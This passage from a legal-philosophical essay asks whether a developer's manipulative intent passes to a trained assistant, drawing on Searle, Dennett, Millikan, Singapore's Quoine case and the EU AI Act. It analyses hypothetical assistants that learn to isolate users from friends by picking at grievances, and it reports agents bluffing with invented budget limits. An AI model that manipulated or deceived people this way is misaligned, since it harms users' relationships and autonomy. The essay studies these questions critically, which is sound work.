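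The main objection to the idea that version B inherits the founder's intent is that a thing can inherit meaning without inheriting the intention that gave it meaning.

Version B may act where a list does not, but that doesn't show that it inherits its developer's intent. *Intentionality and Machines* (Gräbe and Kleemann, 2022) describes a machine's "intention" to generate information as a consequence of the intentions of the people who built it and use it. That is plausible as a claim about causes, but the consequence of an intention needn't be another intention. A burglar alarm rings because a householder wanted to catch burglars, but the alarm doesn't want to catch anyone. An employee may come to intend something because her boss does, but only if she takes up the aim herself.

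A written instruction is a better candidate than a shopping list. Developers commonly give an assistant instructions that it processes before every conversation. If the founder's instructions included the line "Discourage users from phoning their friends," that line would have the same content as her intention, influence what version B writes, and still be there after she sold the company.

A new employee who finds such a memo from her predecessor might adopt its aim, follow it without asking what it is for, or misread it. Which she does depends on her. Likewise, whether version B adopts the aim depends on what version B represents and how it selects its answers, which is what the formal tests of a system's own intent examine. If it passed those tests, it would have an intention acquired from a text. It would have the same intention if the founder had typed the line as a joke and forgotten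 to delete it. The founder's malice would help explain how the line got there, but the system would not have inherited it.

The founder can use version B to manipulate people even if it doesn't share her intent, just as a blackmailer can frighten his victim with a letter that intends nothing. While she runs the company, she counts as the manipulator under an intent-based criterion. Whether the assistant inherits her intent matters mainly after the sale, or to someone who insists that the assistant itself was the manipulator.

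### A vending machine goes to Panama

Searle's distinction seems to imply that a machine can only ever have borrowed meaning, while people have real meaning. Dennett attacks this contrast in a 1980s paper, using the example of a vending machine.

In Dennett's example, an American company builds a machine to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into state Q, and we call those cases mistakes. They are mistakes because the people who designed and use the machine want it to detect quarters, not because of anything inside the machine.

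Suppose someone now ships the vending machine to Panama. According to Dennett, the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck at American mints from the same metal stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. In Panama the machine accepts quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The physical state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", though nobody has changed the mechanism.

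Dennett thinks selection determines when the meaning changed. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the machine because it could detect balboas, its first balboa was a correct detection. If the machine arrived by mistake, accepting its first balboa meant nothing, although people might soon notice that it was useful and adopt it to detect balboas.

Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett thinks it is also true of people. He argues for it with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to sleep until 2401, and you build a robot to carry your capsule and protect it for four centuries. It has to find energy, avoid danger and negotiate with other robots, so you design it to form its own plans. On Searle's view, the robot has no original intentionality however clever it is, because you made it to serve your purposes. But Richard Dawkins described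 human beings as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If serving as a survival machine makes the robot's intentionality derived, then human intentionality is derived too. Dennett concludes that what a shopping list means depends on its part in some larger scheme of purposes, whether the list is on paper or in someone's head.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the distinction for both people and machines, but on different grounds. It defines intentionality as a finite structure, in silicon or brain tissue, that generates correct and independent outputs over some domain. By that standard, version B's answers about tax could have intentionality as good as an accountant's. But the standard concerns correctness, and someone can be right about everything to do with friendship without wanting to end a friendship.

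### Searle's answer

Searle replies that this way of thinking makes everything mental. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ to get there. If as-if intentionality is as real as any other kind, the stone has desires. He also quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with a "decision making ability", and asks whether anyone thinks there is no difference in principle between a gut and a brain.

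The stone isn't much of a problem for Dennett, because nothing selected it for falling. The gut is harder, because natural selection shaped it to detect food and respond. Dennett's remarks about enzymes suggest an answer. An enzyme that corrects errors when proteins are made doesn't know that they are errors. There is a reason for the correction, but natural selection, rather than the enzyme, responded to it. This answer is sensible, but it concedes that a thing can behave exactly as some purpose requires without the purpose being its own.

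Searle also thinks that there are plain facts about who has a mind. In a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he argued that a robot run by beer cans might imitate human behaviour exactly and have no mental states, just as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles. For Searle, mental states are features of the brain caused by its own workings, so people have them regardless of what anyone made them for. Natural selection has no intentions, so human thought can't have borrowed its meaning from there. Dennett acknowledges this difficulty and answers that any chain of borrowed purposes has to end somewhere, and that it ends in a process that responds to reasons without representing them.

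The disagreement is partly about consciousness, which Searle thinks is necessary for understanding any other mental notion. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, agrees that consciousness is special but calls Searle's account of it "highly idiosyncratic". Dennett's own argument seems to me to show less than he wants. The robot story makes it hard to say that having a designer rules out having a mind, but it doesn't follow that what a person means by her thoughts is settled by what selection favoured in her ancestors.

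The founder's intent does not pass to version B on either Searle's view or Dennett's. If Searle is right, version B could intend something only if it had the right sort of inner states, and the founder's desire for users to leave their friends doesn't create such states in a computer. If Dennett is right, version B might have intentions as real as ours despite being an artefact, but intentions that derive from a maker can differ from the maker's own. Dawkins figuratively describes genes as "wanting" copies of themselves, yet people use contraception. Dennett's robot can likewise be talked out of its mission by another robot.

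### What version B is for

A more careful claim would be that version B inherits a purpose in the sense that a heart has one. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known version of this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A thing's "proper function", as she calls it, is roughly the effect that explains why things of its kind were selected and copied. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived and had offspring because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product.

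The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference with a child's toy, a tube of balls with layers inside whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their colour doesn't affect whether they fit through the holes.

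The firm kept version B and copied it to its servers because it raised return visits, so raising them is its most obvious function. The preference shift is also a function only if it helps explain why the firm kept version B. If the shift had contributed nothing to the return rate, it would be like the colour of the balls, but Firm 3's filter test showed that it does contribute, so it is more like their size.

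But a contribution to the score may not be enough to explain the choice. Suppose Firm 2 launches whatever scores highest. Without the shift, version B would still have beaten the old version, by 41% to 40%, so the shift only increased the margin. If Firm 2 instead launches a new version only when return rises by at least 2 points, it would not have launched version B without the shift. Then the shift explains the launch, and causing the shift is one of version B's functions. It has that function even though nobody at Firm 2 knows this, just as hearts had the function of pumping blood before anyone had discovered circulation.

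Firm 3 also left out the filter in order to keep the return visits that the shift brings in. So whatever its rule for launching new versions, the shift is a function of the assistant as Firm 3 runs it. As Duff's test showed, the shift is also Firm 3's chosen means, so Firm 3 intends it. At a Firm 2 with a 2-point rule, the shift is still a function of the assistant, but the firm does not intend it.

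Before any trial, training had already selected among the system's habits of answering, strengthening some and weakening others. If training rewarded return visits, and one habit increased them by making people prefer the assistant to their friends, training strengthened that habit because of its effect on preferences. The habit would then have the function of changing those preferences, even at a firm where version B would have won the trial without it. This earlier selection is harder to trace than a launch decision, because training leaves billions of small adjustments instead of meeting minutes.

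The first copy of a system raises a puzzle that biologists also face. Sober discusses the first *Stegosaurus* with cooling fins, supposing that the fins arose by mutation. He is inclined to say that they were an adaptation only in its descendants, which had them because they cooled. By the same reasoning, the launch gave no function to the copy of version B used in the trial. The copies that millions of people used afterwards do have the function, because the firm made them because of the trial's results.

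Some philosophers of technology tie functions more closely to designers. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* draws on Peter Kroes's distinction between proper and accidental functions. It says that objects with proper functions were designed to serve their purposes, unlike trees that people merely cut down and burn. On this account, the founder's version B has the function of separating people from their friends because she designed it to do that, while Firm 2's version B lacks that function. This is as close as a theory of function comes to saying that a system inherits its developer's intent. But the account fits a screwdriver better than a trained system, because a screwdriver's designer decides the blade's shape, whereas the founder chose an objective and some data, and training produced the behaviour.

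Searle would deny that selection alone can give anything a function. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) quotes him as saying that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". On his view, the heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, but pumping is its function only because we value survival. If he is right, version B is for whatever its users and owners take it to be for, and they may disagree. But assigning a function to the system would not give it intent, just as assigning the function of a bathtub to a large metal object does not make the metal intend to hold water.

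### Hearts, cuckoos and a change of owner

Functions, like intentions, set a standard of success. A heart fails if it stops pumping, and an assistant whose function is to raise return fails if return doesn't rise. This resembles Duff's test of failure, but Duff's test concerns the plan on which an agent acted, and a heart can fail to pump without having planned to.

A newly hatched cuckoo is a closer comparison, because it does something that looks deliberate. It looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. Removing them leaves it with no competition for food. That advantage is the reason cuckoos behave this way, but Dennett, who uses the example, says the chick surely has no inkling of it. He contrasts the chick with a cold-blooded murderer who knows just what he is doing and why, and sees many degrees between the two.

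Version B may be like the chick rolling eggs when it discourages people from phoning their friends. Training could have strengthened the behaviour because it led people to return, even if nothing in the system represents friendship or return visits as things to change. A capable language model might be more like the murderer, but we can't tell how much more from its function. To find out, we would need to know whether the model predicts the effect and adjusts its behaviour to keep producing it.

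A related argument concerns whether models' words have meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Jumbly Grindrod's application of Millikan's theory to language models. According to Grindrod, a model produces words by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the outside world, which is enough to give the words truth-conditions. The paper replies that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally. Millikan's theory may therefore explain how version B's sentences come to be about friends without giving us any reason to think that version B intends to affect anyone's friendships.

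The difference is clear when a system changes hands. Suppose a clinic licenses version B because people who stammer will talk to it for hours, and the practice helps them. The clinic doesn't care how often they come back next month. Version B has a new function there, as the vending machine did in Panama, but the program hasn't changed and will answer the same message as it did before. Intentions normally guide what an agent does. If the founder's malice had been guiding version B's answers, it would either still be guiding them at the clinic or have stopped, and if it had stopped, the answers should change. A function can begin and end with a contract because it explains why someone is running the program and doesn't guide the answers.

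This argument wouldn't trouble Dennett, who thinks that the meaning of a person's thoughts could also change without any change inside her. But he doesn't think the maker's wishes settle what a thing is for. Someone might set out to make a pocket watch and produce something that is useless as a watch but a superb paperweight. Dennett thinks that what a thing does well is usually a more reliable guide to its purpose than what its maker says. On his view, we should study the assistant in version B rather than the founder's diary to find out what the assistant is for.

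Version B may still have the function she gave it after she sells the company, because the new owners keep it for its high return, which is partly due to the shift. This satisfies Klenk, who requires only that an influence have a function and be indifferent to revealing reasons. An intent-based criterion requires more, and it isn't met here because the new owners don't know about the shift and version B has a function but no intent.

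### Means that nobody thought of

So far the founder has wanted exactly what version B does. But training often raises a score in ways the developer hadn't considered. Suppose the founder expected version B to win people over with compliments, and training instead produces a tactic that works better. When a user mentions a friend who was late or forgot a birthday, version B brings it up again a few days later and asks whether it still hurts. Users begin to doubt their friends and confide in the assistant instead.

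The developer intended the system to compliment people. Version B doesn't do that, and she never planned for it to pick at old grievances. If it had inherited her intention, it would intend to flatter people, which doesn't describe what it is doing. She contributed least to the part of its conduct that most deserves to be called manipulative.

The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained is an example of such a mismatch. After they filtered its training data, it began talking people out of travelling. The researchers were looking for harmful behaviour and probably expected to find some, but nobody had given the model that tactic to copy. It was one of the ways to earn a good rating that the filter had not blocked.

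The founder could say that she intended the shift "by whatever means work". That is true of her in a way that it isn't of Firm 1, since the shift is her goal. It makes her responsible for a great deal, just as a man who hires a killer can't excuse himself by saying that he never specified a knife. But the killer chose the knife, so someone intended the stabbing as well as the death. With version B, the founder intended the shift, but perhaps nobody intended the picking at grievances. We can't add that tactic to her intention afterwards, because she didn't know about it when she acted.

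It is also unclear how precisely training picks out a purpose. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the signal from the frog's eye means "fly" or only "small dark moving thing", because the two nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved. Version B raises the same difficulty. Its habit may make people prefer the assistant to their friends, trust their friends less and feel lonelier in the evenings. If these effects always occurred together in training, we can't determine from the training history which one the habit is for. Dennett thinks that in such cases there is no further fact to discover. The founder's intention is far more definite, since she wanted users to leave their friends and might have been sorry to hear that they were lonely. Someone could find out which effect brings people back by building a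 filter that stops one and leaves the others.

Fred Dretske shared Searle's doubts about computers but thought that learning could make a difference. He told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was created but might acquire it. What the engineers build in has only the meaning they assign. Once the machine has learned from its surroundings, its states may come to mean something because of what they did for the machine, rather than what anyone wanted them to mean. If this is right, a trained system might have real intentionality.

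Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken. Some trained systems have something like this line, because the company stops adjusting the model and releases it. But many companies go on training new versions from the ones already in use, and it seems odd for meaning to depend on a release date.

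Dretske's proposal counts against inheritance in any case, because the more of their content version B's states get from its own training, the less they get from the founder. If version B learned in training to represent friends as rivals and to act on that, it would have an intention the founder never had, and we would have to examine version B to establish that intention.

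## Can rules that require intent be applied through the firm?

A rule that requires intent may apply even though a firm's intent doesn't pass into the assistant it trains. Suppose a statute forbids intentionally manipulating a consumer. To violate it, someone has to influence the consumer and someone has to intend that influence. A con man who talks a widow out of her savings does both. When Firm 3 launches version B, the assistant influences the users and the firm intends the result.

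The law could deal with this in three ways:

- By *transfer*, a court could hold that the assistant itself has the intent.
- By *attribution*, a court could treat what the assistant does as the firm's own act and join that act to the firm's intent.
- By *substitution*, a legislature could drop intent from the rule and ask for something else, such as a lack of reasonable care or a harmful effect.

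Transferring the firm's intent to the assistant fails because the assistant can carry out the firm's purpose without sharing it. It would also achieve little, since the assistant can't pay damages or be sent to prison. Attributing the assistant's conduct to the firm is more promising because it doesn't depend on the assistant's mental state, but it works only if the firm already has the required intent. Substituting another requirement for intent can cover firms that lack it, but only by changing the rule.

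### The mother, the nurse and the boy

Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through someone who is innocent. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though neither the nurse nor the boy had a guilty mind.

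Under the Model Penal Code's version of the doctrine of innocent agency, a person is responsible for conduct that he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in, as long as he has the state of mind that the offence requires. The founder who secretly built version B to separate users from their friends fits this well. The doctrine may not even be necessary in her case, since version B isn't a person, and no special rule is needed to hold someone responsible for killing with poison.

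In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay accept the comparison with an innocent child for less capable AI systems that someone uses as an instrument. The comparison is harder to apply to more capable systems, because a human helper who knows the plan and shares its aim is no longer an innocent agent, and the person who sent him becomes an accomplice to his crime. If version B had its own plan to separate people from their friends, it wouldn't be innocent in the ordinary sense. But the law would still not hold it responsible, so the reasoning behind the Code's word "irresponsible" might cover it.

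The mother in *Michael* expected the nurse to give the poison and didn't plan for the boy to do it. Her conviction suggests that an intention needn't include exactly how the result comes about. The same reasoning applies to the founder who expected version B to win users over with compliments, when it learned to pick at old grievances instead. The founder intended the result, so the unexpected method doesn't excuse her. Firm 1, however, never intended the preference shift by any route, and innocent agency can't supply an intention that the person behind the instrument didn't have.

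### Thirteen trades in the night

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how a court can look for a state of mind when only software was acting. Quoine ran an exchange where people traded one cryptocurrency for another, and it kept the market supplied with orders using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. The warning that should have reported the failure was switched off.

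B2C2 traded on the exchange using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange and couldn't run if there were none. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for each Ethereum it sold, when the market rate was about 0.04.

Over the next six days, the supply of orders dwindled. On 19 April, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for about 3,093 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

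Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of this. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and it acted unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were over.

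By four to one, the judges looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he set the price, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He only had to foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one.

The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority agreed. They noted that he had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently, which isn't how a man behaves when his trap has worked. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. (The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the contract. That might have been enough to defeat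 much of Quoine's defence, which makes the discussion of Boonen's mind somewhat less authoritative.)

The majority considered the whole period from when Boonen wrote the code to when the trades took place, because a programmer might discover a problem later and leave the software running to profit from it. The same rule would cover "the person running the algorithm" if that was someone other than the programmer.

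The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, reasoned that any human who saw the trades would have thought something had gone badly wrong. Quoine had similarly asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the deal. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to let software deal for them and hadn't reserved a right to check the results. Mance's approach prevents a company from escaping knowledge by leaving its software unattended. But it attributes to the company a thought that none of its people had at the time. If an employee of Firm 1 had read a few hundred of version B's conversations, she might have noticed that users were giving up on their friends. This would show that Firm 1 should have checked the conversations, but not that it knew what was happening in them.

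### Why the case depended on simple software

The majority repeatedly described the software as deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses to new conditions. They could therefore trace a trade at 10 bitcoins back to the man who had typed in 10, and ask why he had done so.

A trained assistant can be deterministic without anyone having programmed its particular replies. If the company turns off the random element in how version B picks its words, it may give the same reply to the same message every time. Suppose that reply asks a user whether she is still hurt that her friend forgot her birthday. Nobody wrote the reply or a rule that calls for it, so we can't ask a programmer why he put it there. We can ask why the engineers chose 30-day return as their objective, but they chose it because they wanted people to come back.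 Reasoning backwards from version B's behaviour therefore leads to an intention that Firm 1 admits to, and not to an intention to change whom people confide in.

The majority's rule about later knowledge is easier to apply to a trained system because it depends on what people learned while the software was running and why they let it run, regardless of who wrote the response. Firm 3 learned that the shift was producing return visits and kept version B running without the filter for that reason, as the programmer did in the majority's example. Firm 2 also learned of the shift and let version B run, but not in order to profit from it. A rule that requires both knowledge and exploitation therefore covers only Firm 3.

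This analogy from contract law can't settle what manipulation is. The Singapore Court of Appeal was deciding whether to uphold a contract, and said it was adapting existing law in small steps. But it did apply a rule about knowledge to trades that no human knew about, without suggesting that the software knew anything.

### Does it matter where the intent comes from?

Gervais and Nay would go further. They reply to Searle that the law has "never required that intent be 'original'". In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because he had seemed serious. Companies can be guilty of crimes although they have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that two programs make without any human reading them. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law uses intent as a tool to decide which promises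 are binding, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. In their view, a court should therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule. If so, the people and companies behind the system should answer for that conduct.

They don't want the system to become a legal person. They model their approach on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". A federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't protect the company as it would for a user's post. This attributes the act of recommending to TikTok, but doesn't establish what anyone there intended by it.

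The argument is convincing about contracts. The buyer of the farm relied on what the seller wrote, and it would be unfair to let the seller out of the contract because he was privately joking. A rule against intentional manipulation has a different purpose, which is to separate people who set out to change someone in a certain way from people who do it by accident. A court can't make that distinction without asking what they were trying to do.

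Gervais and Nay also barely distinguish inferring an intention from assigning one. When a jury infers that a man meant to kill because he reloaded his gun and fired again, it is trying to discover an intention he actually had. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, by contrast, the court was willing to enforce the sale whether or not the seller had intended it. Courts can infer Firm 3's intention from the filter test, as the jury does, but they would have to assign one to Firm 1.

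Gervais and Nay report two experiments to show that AI systems behave purposefully. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the researchers' setup removed software it needed, blocked its access to files and corrupted its settings. In fifty trials, it never switched to a different task, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They made up budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, though nobody had told them to bluff.

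These results need independent checking, because the AI system Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation with little human guidance. The first experiment also tested persistence with a goal that someone had written down. Nobody wrote the preference shift into version B's objective, so the result gives little reason to think that version B is pursuing it. The bluffing is more relevant because nobody had specified that tactic. Gervais and Nay sensibly conclude from it that a company that releases such agents will find it harder to say it had no idea they might deceive people. That conclusion concerns the company's recklessness and doesn't require the agents to intend anything.

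They write that if a chatbot meant to maximise retention succeeds by exploiting emotional vulnerabilities, the harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". But the goal was retention, and Firm 1 would have achieved it just as well if everyone had returned for help with their taxes. The phrase is more accurate for Firm 3, though even there the shift is a means to the goal and not the goal itself.

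### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would mostly replace tests of intent with an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. They argue that today's AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a rule that depends on intention might let companies do through a program what they couldn't legally do through an employee.

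One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is libel. Someone asks a chatbot to list the crimes another person has committed, and it invents some. If the victim is a public figure, American law requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes no sense to ask this about the chatbot. Ayres and Balkin compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care, for example by testing it and adding filters.

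Ayres and Balkin explain that some legal rules depend on what a defendant was actually thinking because people who were liable for every honest mistake would say less, and some valuable speech would be lost. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

Software has no freedom for liability to restrict, but the company that pays the damages does. A company that is liable for every harm a reasonable designer would have prevented may withdraw an assistant that helps most of its users. We accept that risk with cars and medicines, and it may be worth accepting here too, but the argument for accepting it has to address the freedom of companies and their users.

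Ayres and Balkin also propose that the law presume an AI program intends any reasonably foreseeable result of its conduct. They cite the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law, which treats a person as having desired a result if he *knows* that it is certain or substantially certain to follow. The Restatement's rule covers Firm 2, which is practically certain of the shift. It doesn't cover Firm 1, because a result can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. The presumption depends on what someone could have foreseen rather than what they knew, so it turns a rule about intent into one about carelessness.

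An American bill would make the same change explicitly. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would remove the need to prove a guilty state of mind for securities violations involving AI. The defendant would be liable unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. This would close the gap for trading algorithms, whose legality in the United States can depend on whether anyone intended to manipulate the market, without requiring anyone to attribute that intent to the algorithm or the bank that used it.

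### From a designer's aim to a chatbot's

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, tries to keep intent in the test by saying that an AI system can intend to manipulate users because its designer intended to. This sounds as if the designer's intent transfers to the system, but his examples are mostly about what designers intend or ought to foresee.

Krook begins with Replika, a companion chatbot whose developer promised an "actual emotional connection" in its app-store description. He infers that the company directly intended its users to form a bond with the chatbot. The description is good evidence of that intent, and much better than a retention metric, because in it the company named the change it wanted. It doesn't by itself show that the company intended to manipulate users, since a dating agency also hopes its customers will form attachments.

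Krook uses Bentham's idea of oblique intention to argue that Replika's designers indirectly intended people to spend long periods on the app. A company that chooses an engagement objective would usually intend those long periods directly, and users' attachment might be a side effect.

Finally, he says that intention can be imputed from what a designer should have foreseen, such as that an absorbing social media feed will leave people isolated. A designer can then count as intending something he never thought of. The first two steps attribute real attitudes to the company, but this one substitutes what the designer should have foreseen for what he intended, and still calls it intention.

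Krook also discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow said he would still be alive without them. Krook observes that the company's direct aim was to offer an engaging, friendly experience, and that a user's death didn't serve even its interest in holding people's attention. If that is correct, the company had no relevant intention to attribute. Any case against it would have to rest on what it knew, what it should have done or what the chatbot caused.

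### "The objective, or the effect"

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act allows an effect to substitute for an objective. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

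The words "or the effect" mean that the article can apply even if nobody aimed to distort behaviour. Krook's account of the article mentions only the objective, and he concludes that someone would have to prove the intention of the chatbot's creators or users. He adds that the Act understands intention as reasonable foreseeability, which he calls circular, but he takes that definition from a 2023 European Parliament draft. The preamble to the final Act says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. It doesn't follow that a company intends everything it could have foreseen. The preamble also says that the company needn't have intended the significant harm.

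The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, since it could require that somebody chose the technique because it manipulates. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices take a broader view. They accept that a system can manipulate people within the meaning of the ban even if neither the company that made it nor the company using it intended this. The system might have learned the technique from its training data, or because training on human feedback rewarded it. Something very similar happened to the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings.

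The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. It is hard to see what "purposefully" adds if no person needs a purpose. The word may describe the technique, and so exclude accidental influence. On that reading, the proper function of a trained habit might be enough, even if no one intended it.

If the Commission is right, all four firms are in the same position and would argue about harm instead of intent. They could say that preferring an assistant to a friend isn't a significant harm, or that users knew what they were doing. A regulator would then need evidence about what happened to users after they changed, which Firm 3's filter test doesn't provide.

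The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, also doesn't require intent. The largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks from the design of their services, including risks to physical and mental well-being. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm people, especially children, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding, which isn't a final decision.

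A platform can break the rule by failing to check for the risk, so the Commission didn't have to show that TikTok wanted anyone to become addicted or knew they would. If the Act applied to the invented firms, Firm 1 couldn't defend itself by saying it had never asked about friendships, and cancelling the survey would count against Firm 4 whatever its email said.

### The four firms compared

The table gives each firm's result under different criteria. All the results concern the preference shift, not the increase in return visits.

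| | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 never suspects the shift | no | no | no | yes |
| Firm 2 measures the shift | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Firm 3 learns that the shift raises return and leaves out the filter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Firm 4 suspects the shift and cancels the survey | no | yes, through willful blindness | yes | yes |

The answers for Firms 2 and 4 under purpose would change to "yes" if their managers were counting on the shift to bring people back. Firm 4's "yes" under knowledge holds only if the shift counts as an existing fact about the product. The answers under recklessness assume that the risk was substantial and unjustified, and those under effect assume that the shift is bad for people.

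The tests for knowledge and recklessness produce the same results here only because of the firms chosen for the example. A fifth firm that thought a shift was possible but unlikely, and launched without checking, could meet the test for recklessness but not the test for knowledge.

### Is stretched intent an effect test in disguise?

A critic might say that once courts can attribute, impute and presume intent, they will find it wherever they dislike the result, and that it would be more honest to judge the result directly.

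We can test whether a criterion measures intent by keeping the effect the same and changing what the firm knew and wanted. Version B has the same effect at all four firms, so a criterion that gives the same result for all of them isn't measuring intent. Purpose passes because it separates Firm 3 from the others, and knowledge and recklessness pass because they separate Firm 1. Attribution also passes, provided it joins the assistant's conduct to an intention the firm really had. A rule that a firm intends "whatever works" fails because it applies to all four.

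Ayres and Balkin's presumption does only a little better. It would exempt a firm whose product had an effect nobody could have foreseen, but it would apply to every firm whose product had a foreseeable effect, whatever the firm actually thought. That is effectively a negligence standard, which is a legitimate basis for liability.

Gervais and Nay have a different problem. They suggest five factors for deciding whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

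1. how independently it acts
2. whether it persists with a goal
3. whether its design encourages people to rely on it
4. how hard its behaviour is to explain
5. how risky the setting is

These factors mostly describe the assistant and where people use it, so they are much the same for all four firms. The fourth is an especially odd sign of intent. If nobody can reconstruct why version B did something, that may be a good reason to excuse an injured user from proving what the company intended, but it isn't a reason to believe that the company intended it. Gervais and Nay could reply that they never claimed to discover intentions, only to determine when companies should be responsible. That is fair, but then they could replace "intentional" with "responsible" without changing their meaning.

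We can also change the effect and keep the intention the same. Suppose Firm 3 leaves out the filter to keep the extra return visits, but its new users are unusually attached to their friends and none of them change. Firm 3 has tried to bring about the shift and failed. The attempt could still violate a rule about purpose, but not a pure effect test. Article 5(1)(a) covers some failures of this kind because it names the objective as well as the effect, although significant harm would still have to be likely.

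If a court calls Firm 1's carelessness intentional to help the firm's users, the insurer may refuse to pay those users, because liability insurance often excludes harm that the policyholder intended. And if Firms 1 and 3 both count as intentional manipulators, Firm 3 has less reason to install its filter, because it will have the same label with or without it.

### When one company trains the model and another sets the metric

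The firms discussed so far trained their own assistants, but many companies build products on a model that someone else trained. Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a general model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model and licenses it to an app company, which tries different instructions and settings and keeps whichever brings the most people back after 30 days. The laboratory knows from its tests that the model tends to draw out people's troubles, but not how the app company will choose between settings. The app company knows which settings bring people back, but it has never asked its users about their friends.

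This is like the divided firm, except that the people who each have part of the knowledge work for different companies. The collective knowledge doctrine added together what the employees of one bank knew, and gives no reason to add one company's knowledge to another's. Neither company may therefore meet a criterion that requires knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal was willing to consider the mind of the programmer or of the person running the algorithm, so either company could supply the whole of a guilty state of mind, but this doesn't imply that a court could combine parts supplied by each.

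The case is easier if one company knows all the relevant facts. If the app company runs a filter test, finds that the shift brings people back and leaves the filter out, it is in the position of Firm 3, even if someone else trained the model. The laboratory is then a supplier, and after *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a general awareness that some customers chase engagement would not by itself make it a participant. Helping this customer strengthen the shift, knowing why the customer wanted it, might be enough.

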